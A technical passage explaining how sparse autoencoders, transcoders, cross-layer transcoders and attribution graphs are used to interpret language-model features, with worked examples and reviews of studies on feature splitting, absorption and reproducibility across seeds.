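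This argument depends on the concepts mostly appearing one at a time. When A and B are present together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. Rebuilding it from the features for A and B incurs a penalty of 2, while a separate feature for "A and B" would incur a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore favours a separate feature for any combination that is common enough, whether or not a person would call it one concept.

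Having more features than dimensions also makes encoding difficult, since many different sets of feature activations could add up to the same vector. Sparsity narrows the choice, but finding the sparsest set exactly is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly for this reason, and partly because they were concerned that a more powerful method might recover information that the model itself cannot use. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so it should extract roughly what the model can.

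In the largest of the three Sonnet SAEs, about 65% of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving fewer than 12 million that were. Bricken and colleagues dealt with such "dead" features by periodically resetting them to match inputs that the SAE rebuilt badly.

### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty makes an SAE underestimate how strongly concepts are present. Suppose a concept is present with strength *s*, and one feature, with activation *f*, has exactly the right direction. The loss is (*s* − *f*)² + λ*f*, where λ is the weight of the penalty. This is smallest at *f* = *s* − λ/2, so the SAE underestimates the concept's strength by λ/2 and misses the concept if *s* is below λ/2. Newer SAEs often avoid this by changing the rule that decides which features are active.

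Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, sets out the three common rules. Each starts from the feature's pre-activation, the number *e_i*·*x* + *b_i* that the encoder computes first. ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation. TopK keeps the *k* largest positive ones and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold and keeps the pre-activation only if it is above that threshold. Here is what they do with four made-up pre-activations:

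| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| ReLU | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| TopK, *k* = 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.5, 1.5, 0.3, 0.3 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

TopK needs no L1 penalty, because *k* already limits the number of active features. The public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M that Li studied keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token. TopK's disadvantage is that a feature can switch off because another one became stronger. Under JumpReLU, each feature depends only on its own pre-activation, and the number of active features can vary from token to token.

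### What the loss leaves out

The loss doesn't measure whether a person can understand a feature. Templeton and colleagues found that SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, so they call the loss a useful proxy, but they had little confidence that it was the best thing to optimise. If some regularity in the activations accounts for enough variance, a feature for it will lower the loss, even if nobody can describe the regularity.

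The loss also doesn't measure how later layers use a feature, so an SAE could learn a direction that is present in the activations but has no effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues point out that this makes a feature's effects an independent check on its label. If a feature is active on Arabic text and also raises the logits of Arabic tokens, the agreement supports the label, because nothing in the SAE's training required it. They leave open whether models are really composed of such features or the features are just a convenient description.

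### Features as circuit nodes

To build a circuit from SAE features, one has to deal with the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Marks and colleagues treat it as a node. They write each activation as

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$$

where the error ε is whatever is missing from the reconstruction. Adding ε back restores the original activation exactly, so the model's output doesn't change, and every feature and every error now counts as a part of the model that one can intervene on. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. The errors made up between 1% and 15% of the variance.

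The next step is to find out which nodes matter for a behaviour. For subject–verb agreement, Marks and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured how much more probable the model made "are" than "is" (the difference in log probability, *m*). A node's indirect effect is the change in *m* when the model reads "The teacher" but the node takes the value it has for "The teachers". Measuring this separately for every feature would take far too many runs, so they estimated it from the gradient:

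$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f}\,\left(f_{\text{teachers}} - f_{\text{teacher}}\right)$$

If a feature's activation rises from 0.5 to 2.5 between the prompts, and *m* rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect on *m* is 0.8. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every node at once. The estimate was accurate for most nodes but too low in the earliest layers, so the researchers instead averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. They kept the nodes whose effect was above a threshold and selected edges similarly.

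The resulting circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause has two pathways. Both start with features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural. One goes directly to features that promote matching verb forms. The other carries the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model needs to choose the verb, using features that detect the clause's boundaries.

The circuit also included error nodes, which have no labels. Each is a whole vector that may contain many concepts the SAE missed, so an error node with a large effect marks a gap in the explanation. Removing all the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing the errors for MLP and attention outputs did less harm. Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect when the SAEs were better.

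### Transcoders

The edges in such a circuit are harder to interpret when they pass through an MLP block. An SAE can find features before and after the block, but the neurons in between still do the computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. As a result, how much an upstream feature contributes to a downstream one depends on the rest of the input.

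How much a feature contributes to a ReLU neuron's output depends on the neuron's other inputs. Suppose an upstream feature adds 2 to the neuron's input. If the other inputs add up to 3, the output rises from 3 to 5, so the feature contributes 2. If they add up to −1, it contributes 1, and if they add up to −5, it contributes nothing because the output stays at zero. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. A researcher can't tell from that prompt alone whether the first feature would activate the second on other prompts, or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

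A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP block's computation. It has the same encoder and decoder equations as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the block's output from the block's input.

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The only nonlinearity is now the one that decides how active each feature is. An upstream feature *s* adds *f_s d_s* to the residual stream, and a downstream feature *t* in a later layer reads the stream by taking the dot product with *e_t*. The direct contribution of *s* to *t* at the same token is therefore

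$$f_s \,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

If the upstream activation is 2 and the dot product is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. On a prompt where the upstream activation is 5, the contribution is 1.5. The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every input. (Most models also rescale the residual stream before each MLP block by a factor that depends on the input, which multiplies all the contributions to *t* equally.) The contribution from *s* is added to those from all the other features in the pre-activation of *t*, and the total determines whether *t* becomes active. This contribution covers only the direct path from *s* to *t*, and *s* may also influence *t* through attention heads or other features.

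Fixed connections let researchers learn about a feature without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues took a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small and computed how much each token in the vocabulary would contribute to it. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

However, a fixed connection between two features can be strong and never have any effect. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many were to features with no clear relation to games. Millions of features share one residual stream, so some pairs have a large dot product even though they are never active together. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removed much of this interference, but it handles inhibition badly,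 because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time.

Using a transcoder also requires a stronger assumption than using an SAE. An SAE only redescribes activations that the model has already computed, whereas a transcoder does the block's computation in its own way and might predict the right output by a different method from the model's.

### Cross-layer transcoders

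A standard transcoder predicts the output of one MLP block. If several blocks in a row strengthen the same concept, a circuit built from standard transcoders will contain a chain of nearly identical features. Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:".

They therefore used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. It has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. The predicted output of the MLP block in layer ℓ is the sum of what all the features up to that layer write to it:

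$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} \sum_i f_{k,i}\; d_{k,i}^{\,\to \ell}$$

where *f_{k,i}* is the activation of feature *i* in layer *k*. Training adds up the reconstruction errors for all layers. The features follow the JumpReLU rule, and the sparsity penalty levels off as an activation grows, so it charges little extra for making an active feature stronger.

With the cross-layer transcoder, the Copenhagen chain collapsed into features in the first layer. On a similar prompt, the average path from the input tokens to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for standard transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can hide real steps. The standard transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features activating each other back and forth, which doesn't appear in the cross-layer graph. If the model really works that way, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

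The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 22%. A cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features for a small 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token.

### The replacement model

A replacement model uses the cross-layer transcoder in place of every MLP block and keeps the original attention heads. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), such a model should explain the behaviour on its own, and changing something in it should have the same effect as making the same change in the original model.

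Current replacement models don't fully meet either requirement. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, where they cause further errors.

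To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which corrects these errors. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, and add these differences back as error nodes. They also fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from that run. The resulting model matches the original exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for that input, because the errors are different for every input.

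Adding the transcoder's errors back guarantees the exact match, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. An untrained transcoder would also match, but its error nodes would account for almost all of the computation. The important measure is how much of the computation passes through features.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

The nodes of an attribution graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. With the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear, so the edge from *s* to *t* is the activation of *s* multiplied by the total strength of the linear paths between them.

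These include paths through attention heads, which can link features at different tokens. For one head, the contribution is

$$f_s \; a_{ts} \; (e_t^\top W_{OV}\, d_s)$$

where *a_ts* is now the fixed weight that the head gives to the token of *s* from the token of *t*. If the activation is 2, the attention weight 0.5 and the last factor 0.8, the head adds 0.8 to the pre-activation of *t*. Unlike the direct path, this contribution depends on the prompt through the attention weight as well as the activation. Adding up all the edges into a feature, along with its constant, gives its pre-activation exactly.

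The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They ignore the signs of the edge weights and rescale them so that the weights entering each node add up to 1. Multiplying the weights along a path to the output then gives that path's share of the influence on the output, and adding up the shares of all the paths from a node gives that node's influence. They keep the most influential nodes. For one acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, a looser setting left 236, and a stricter one left 27.

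The same calculation measures how much of the graph the features explain. Suppose an output token gets 60% of its input from one feature and 40% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its own input from the prompt's tokens and half from another error node. Only 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the influence can be traced from the prompt to the output without starting at an error node. This is the replacement score. On one example prompt, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with standard transcoders. A more lenient score, which gives credit for each important node whose inputs are mostly features, was 0.80 and 0.78. (Ameisen and colleagues call it "completeness", but it has nothing to do with the ablation score of that name, and higher is better.)

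The rule for selecting active features also affects these scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) limits the total number of active features across layers instead of giving each layer the same number. With 360 active features per token, this raised the average replacement score over 100 prompts by 0.04.

Some prompts produce graphs that explain very little. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what activated the features behind its refusal. The graphs also show only active features. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining an answer about a famous person might require knowing that these features were inactive, but researchers have to add them to the graph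 by hand.

The graph is also a hypothesis about the original model, as the Dallas example showed. Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly one feature influences another in the graph with the effect of ablating the upstream feature in the original model, and found a correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes to the original model and the replacement model, the effects one layer later were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers.

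Li identifies one reason such predictions can fail, which is that the standard calculation assumes an intervention changes how strongly the downstream features are active, but not which ones. Across five public pairs of TopK SAEs, zeroing one feature changed the set of active features in the next layer 74% to 89% of the time. The features that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in activations. Applying the TopK rule again to the predicted pre-activations cut the median error from 0.74 to 0.12 on one pair, but made predictions of the model's choice of verb less accurate. Li tested SAEs for small models, and the problem probably depends a good deal on the selection rule, because in the one pair that used ReLU, features switching on or off accounted for only about 5% of the change.

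### Learned nodes for attention

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information the heads moved, but not why they attended where they did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Their graph traced the answer "B" mainly to the "B" in the list of options, without showing how the model had picked out 1945.

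SAEs can at least provide nodes for attention outputs. Kissane and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2 Small, for example, turn each attention layer's output into features. That output is a sum over heads and earlier tokens, so researchers can calculate how much each head and each token contributed to a feature. But several heads may contribute to one feature, and the SAE doesn't show why any of them attended to a particular token.

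He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the attention layer with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which is roughly to attention what a transcoder is to an MLP block. Lorsa predicts the layer's output using thousands of small heads, each of which reads one direction from earlier tokens and writes one direction. At each token, a TopK rule keeps only the most active heads. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 original heads in a layer, and 128 are active at each token.

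On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads do work that the model spreads over several of its original heads. For example, one Lorsa head in Pythia-160M performs induction for the word "you", which the model splits almost equally between two original heads.

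Each Lorsa head's output lies along a single direction, but its attention pattern may still depend on many things. Performance dropped when He and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions that a head uses to compute its attention pattern, so they kept as many as in the original model and had groups of Lorsa heads share them.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the attention pattern directly. A head's score for a pair of tokens is *h_t*ᵀ*W_QK h_s*, so if an SAE writes each residual stream vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

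$$h_t^\top W_{QK}\, h_s = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(t)\, f_j(s)\; \left(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \dots$$

The remaining terms contain the SAEs' constants and errors. Each term in the double sum is the amount that a pair of features, one at the attending token and one at the other token, raises or lowers the score. Researchers can list the largest terms and read the labels of their features. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph, so they know which heads' scores to examine.

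For the question about the war, the important heads attended to "correct answer" features on option B (1945), and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Results from suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option supported this account. In the "Aunt Sally" example of induction, some heads matched names in general and the names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers prevented these heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested typical names for aunts.

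A high score does not guarantee that a token gets attention, because attention also depends on the other tokens' scores. Explaining why a head attended to one token may therefore require knowing why the others scored low, which Kamath and colleagues have to work out by hand.

The number of routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, which makes it hard to work out each head's contribution. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using SAE features from the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. But the edges then pass through the original MLP blocks, so their strengths again depend on the input, and the main advantage of transcoders is lost. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead splits the space in which a head compares tokens into a few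 interpretable parts.

OpenMOSS, the group at Fudan University that developed Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* calls the result a complete replacement model because learned features replace both the MLP blocks and the attention layers. It is available for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Each Lorsa node in a circuit graph comes with a list of the features and pairs of features that contributed most to where it attended. Neuronpedia also shows a version of the Dallas graph with these nodes, where readers can look up why information moved from one token to another.

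Replacing both MLP and attention layers keeps the MLP connections fixed, but it can introduce more error. When Kamath and colleagues replaced attention layers with a similar kind of transcoder, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

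## Are learned features easier to interpret than neurons, and does each have one meaning?

Researchers have had to test interpretability separately because the training loss doesn't measure it. Their comparisons consistently favour features over neurons, although some used a weak baseline. Features do not always have exactly one meaning, however. They can split, merge and leave gaps, and a second training run on the same model produces a partly different set.

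### Human ratings in a small model

Bricken and colleagues compared the 512 neurons of their one-layer model with the 4,096 features of an SAE trained on those neurons' activations. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated a sample of these units without being told which were neurons and which were features. The examples that activate a unit most strongly can be misleading, so he used examples from its whole range of activations. The researchers divided that range into 11 equal intervals, and he scored intervals separately against his overall hypothesis about the unit. The score reflected how confident he was in the hypothesis, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the tokens that the unit promotes.

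One rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis. The researchers considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8.

This comparison uses the same model, layer and rating procedure for features and neurons. It favours features a little, because the team left out the roughly 11% of features that were never active or were active on less than one token in a million. Jermyn may also have been able to guess which units were features, since a unit that is active on only one kind of text is more likely to be a feature than a neuron.

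The team repeated the comparison with a language model, Claude, in place of the human rater. Claude described each unit from examples of its activations, and its descriptions predicted new activations better for features than for neurons. Another test was harder because Claude had to predict a unit's outputs from a description of its inputs. Claude judged whether particular tokens were among those the unit promotes, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

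Features are also active on fewer tokens than neurons, so a description of a feature has less to cover. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) cites earlier work that reduced this advantage by counting only the *k* most active neurons in a layer. Features still scored much higher than neurons, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the gap.

Even after any adjustment of this kind, features keep the advantage of outnumbering neurons eight to one, so each feature can cover a narrower range of text. SAEs are designed for this, but it also means that labeling the whole layer requires labeling eight times as many units.

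### Features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues made a similar comparison in a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using their SAE with about 1 million features. They had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random features and 100 random MLP neurons and predict their activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for features. The researchers also inspected 50 features and 50 neurons themselves and found the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

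They also checked whether the SAE's residual-stream features simply copied individual neurons from earlier layers. For a random subset of features, they calculated the correlation with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, which means it accounted for at most about 9% of the variance in the feature's activation. They also looked at the best-matching neurons for some of the features and saw almost no resemblance in meaning.

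Bricken and colleagues had found the same in their small model. The neuron that best matched a feature for Hebrew text had a correlation of only 0.1 with it, and no neuron had Hebrew among its top examples. Someone looking only at neurons would have had no reason to suspect that the model distinguished Hebrew.

The Sonnet comparison is less controlled than the one in the small model because the features came from the residual stream and the neurons from MLP blocks. Comparing the features with residual stream coordinates would have kept the location fixed, but MLP neurons are the fairer baseline because they have a privileged basis.

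### Units shared between concepts

These comparisons rely on a person or a language model to judge descriptions. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, instead used text with known labels, such as parts of speech. For each label, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. They then divided the number of units on every list by the number on at least one.

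For four parts of speech in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the shared proportion was about 38% for the model's own units, about 18% for an SAE with 16,000 features, and lower still for one with 65,000. The researchers also scored, from 0 to 1, how well each unit's range of activations separates the labels. For 14 categories of encyclopedia entry, the average score was 0.41 for the model's own units, 0.62 for the smaller SAE and 0.68 for the larger one.

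The baseline is weak because Fereidouni and colleagues use "neuron" for a coordinate of a layer's hidden state, which has no privileged basis. The result therefore shows that features mix parts of speech less than arbitrary directions do, and MLP neurons would be a harder comparison. The separation score is also 1 for any unit whose activations all belong to one label, even a feature that happened to be active on a single word. And a unit that appears in every list need not be polysemantic, because a feature for the start of a sentence could be strongly active on both nouns and verbs.

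Their attempts to remove a concept from the model give better evidence about whether each feature has one meaning. Two of the methods suppress a unit only partly, depending on its activation or on how well it identifies the concept. These were more selective with features than with the model's own units in 38 and 40 of 40 comparisons. Setting the relevant units to zero was more selective with features in only 19 of 40. If each of these features had represented only the target concept, zeroing them should have worked well too.

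### Transcoders compared with SAEs

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose compared SAE features with transcoder features. They trained both kinds of model for the same MLP blocks, on the same text, with the same number of features and the same number active per token. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from the block's input to its output, so the features only have to account for the part of the output that the map doesn't capture.

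Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of about 500 features from each network. It then used each description to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature; half of them did. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions and how much the loss of the model being studied rose when the researchers replaced its real activations with the learned network's output. Each network had 32 active features per token.

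| Model | SAE: accuracy | Skip transcoder: accuracy | SAE: rise in loss | Skip transcoder: rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

An ordinary transcoder for Pythia-160M reached 78.7%, but with a larger rise in loss than the SAE (1.23%). Transcoders therefore needed the skip connection to do better on both measures. The drawback is that information passing through the linear map bypasses the features, and Paulo and colleagues left interpreting that map to later work.

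The descriptions of transcoder features also stayed accurate at lower activations, where SAE features more often respond to something else. This suggests transcoder features are closer to having one meaning, at least in these models.

The true units of these models are unknown, so nobody can check the features against them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a test on a transformer whose true units are known, because each MLP block adds up a few vectors from a fixed set of 8,192. The researchers trained SAEs and transcoders with 8,192 features each, at different levels of sparsity and with several rules for selecting active features. Transcoders did better than SAEs on every measure in every configuration.

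The SAE could have learned the true vectors as its decoder, but its task didn't require it to. An SAE is given the output it has to reconstruct, so any sparse code for that output will do. A transcoder is given only the block's input, so it has to learn both which inputs activate a unit and what the unit then outputs. The test suits transcoders, though, because the MLP blocks in this model, unlike ordinary ones, have almost the same form as a TopK transcoder.

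### Feature splitting

Even if a feature is easier to interpret than a neuron, it may not correspond to a single concept in the model. One reason for doubt is feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same activations. The SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits, and it seemed to be active throughout such strings. The SAE with 4,096 features had three. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The researchers could not at first see a rule for the third, but they eventually worked out that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 features had many more base64 features. In an even larger SAE, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

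Each of the three base64 features has a meaning one can state, so splitting doesn't make features polysemantic. But because of splitting, the number of nodes in a circuit depends on the SAE as well as the model. A researcher who uses the smallest SAE would draw one base64 node where a researcher who uses a larger one would draw three.

Bricken and colleagues found that features may both split and merge from one SAE to the next, so their relationships don't form a simple tree.

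### Feature absorption

Absorption is a more troublesome form of splitting. A feature appears to track a general concept but stays inactive in some cases where the concept is clearly present, because a more specific feature covers those cases instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that the sparsity penalty causes this when one concept always implies another.

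For example, "starts with S" is a parent concept and "is the word *short*" is its child, because every instance of the child is also an instance of the parent. If the model represents the parent and child as the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation vector is (1, 1) for "short" and (1, 0) for another word that starts with S, such as "snake".

An SAE can learn a separate feature for each concept, with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). It can also keep the parent's decoder vector and give the child's feature the vector (1, 1), which includes the parent. The length of (1, 1) is √2, or about 1.41, so the L1 penalties, leaving out λ, are:

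| Word | Separate: parent, child | Penalty | Merged: parent, child | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| "short" | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1.41 |

Both arrangements rebuild both vectors exactly. The merged one has a lower penalty on "short" and the same penalty on "snake", so training favours it. The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the encoder vector for the "starts with S" feature is (1, −1), the dot product is 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short", so the feature switches off only for "short".

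There is also no benefit in stopping halfway. Let δ be the share of the parent's direction that the child's feature has taken over. On "short", the parent's feature then has an activation of 1 − δ, and the child's decoder vector is (δ, 1), so the penalty is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

The penalty falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Chanin and colleagues proved the result for a simpler penalty that ignores the length of the decoder vector and falls from 2 to 1. A TopK rule also favors merging, because it frees one of the *k* places for another feature.

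The merger adds no error and requires only two features because the child never appears without its parent. If the child sometimes appeared alone, the vector would be (0, 1), but the merged feature would still write (1, 1), giving a squared error of 1. For two independent concepts, an SAE would therefore need a third feature for the combination, in addition to the two separate ones.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with synthetic data. They created four concepts with directions at right angles and trained SAEs with four features. When the concepts appeared independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. When one concept (the child) could appear only with another (the parent), the SAE merged them as described. A weaker version occurred even when the child appeared alone 5% of the time. The parent's feature then stayed on when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

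In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one feature looks like a detector for words that start with S, and its top examples would support that label. It is active on most such words but not on "short", although the model can spell "short". A feature for "short" is active instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with the general "starts with S" direction as the first feature's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction.

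To test whether this contribution matters, the researchers asked the model for the word's first letter and ablated features one at a time. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. The effect was no longer significant when they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction before ablating it, so the model was using the spelling information inside the "short" feature.

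Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in SAEs with more features or fewer active at once. They probably undercounted, because they recorded a case only if the main features were completely inactive and a single other feature clearly dominated. But they tested only first letters, where every word falls under some letter. Other hierarchies may be less strict, in which case absorption should be partial.

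Absorption can leave gaps in a circuit. If an SAE had absorbed the direction for "in Texas" into a "Dallas" feature, a graph of the Dallas prompt might show no "Texas" node at that layer, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model hadn't yet retrieved the state. The "Dallas" feature's top examples wouldn't reveal the mistake, since they would all mention Dallas. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged a related gap in their evidence. They could check that a concept was present when its feature was active, but found it much harder to measure how reliably the feature was active when the concept was present.

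Absorption seems to affect transcoders too. Paulo and colleagues found about as much of it in transcoders as in SAEs, though their measurements were noisy.

### Dependence on dictionary size

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an idealised set of features exists, and that smaller SAEs cover the same ground with less specific features. If splitting only makes features more specific, a large enough SAE might find the model's basic units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using SAEs for GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 features.

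In one experiment, features from a larger SAE were added to a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information and now counted it twice. Others made it better, because they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing like it. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. So small SAEs leave some things out, as well as describing others coarsely.

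A different problem is that large SAEs combine separate concepts into single features. Leask and colleagues explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles, the combined feature lowers the penalty by the same amount as in the absorption example. An SAE with enough features will therefore learn "blue square" even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

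To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. This meta-SAE rebuilt each of 49,152 feature directions from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. A feature for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. As a check, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of a feature's components and tried to pick the feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

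The decompositions were far from complete, because the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the feature directions. They also don't prove that "Einstein" is the wrong unit. A model might well have a distinct representation of Einstein that happens to lie close to those of other scientists and other Germans. What the experiment does undermine is the idea that making an SAE larger brings it steadily closer to indivisible units. (The study covered only two small models, and none of its SAEs was as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.)

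### Dependence on the random seed

Features also vary between SAEs of the same size. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features of the two SAEs twice, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

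In an SAE with about 32,000 features on one MLP block of Pythia-160M, 42% of the features were shared, compared with only 30% in an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia block, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.1 and responded to something unrelated. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but a single SAE evidently misses many interpretable features that another would find.

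The overlap between SAEs depends on how they are trained. Longer training increased it, while more features or more active features reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small L1 SAEs for GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the features that don't recur. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with about 16,000 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. This average is much higher than the 42% for Pythia, but the model and SAE size differ, and the matching rule was looser.

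The unstable features were active on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still had much less effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions. Their descriptions were also more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features.

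These features did not recur individually, but the set of directions they covered together largely did. To see how this can happen, suppose activations spread evenly over a plane. Two perpendicular axes can describe every point in it, and rotating both axes together gives an equally good description. Two SAEs may therefore learn the same plane but different axes. A researcher who labelled the axes would be reading meaning into an arbitrary choice, but could still make reliable claims about the plane.

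Neurons don't have this problem, because everyone who studies the same model starts with the same neurons. Across different models, though, features seem to match more closely than neurons do. Bricken and colleagues trained a second copy of their one-layer model from a different seed, then trained a new SAE on it. The median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other copy was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Part of that gap may be because there were eight times as many features as neurons to choose a match from.

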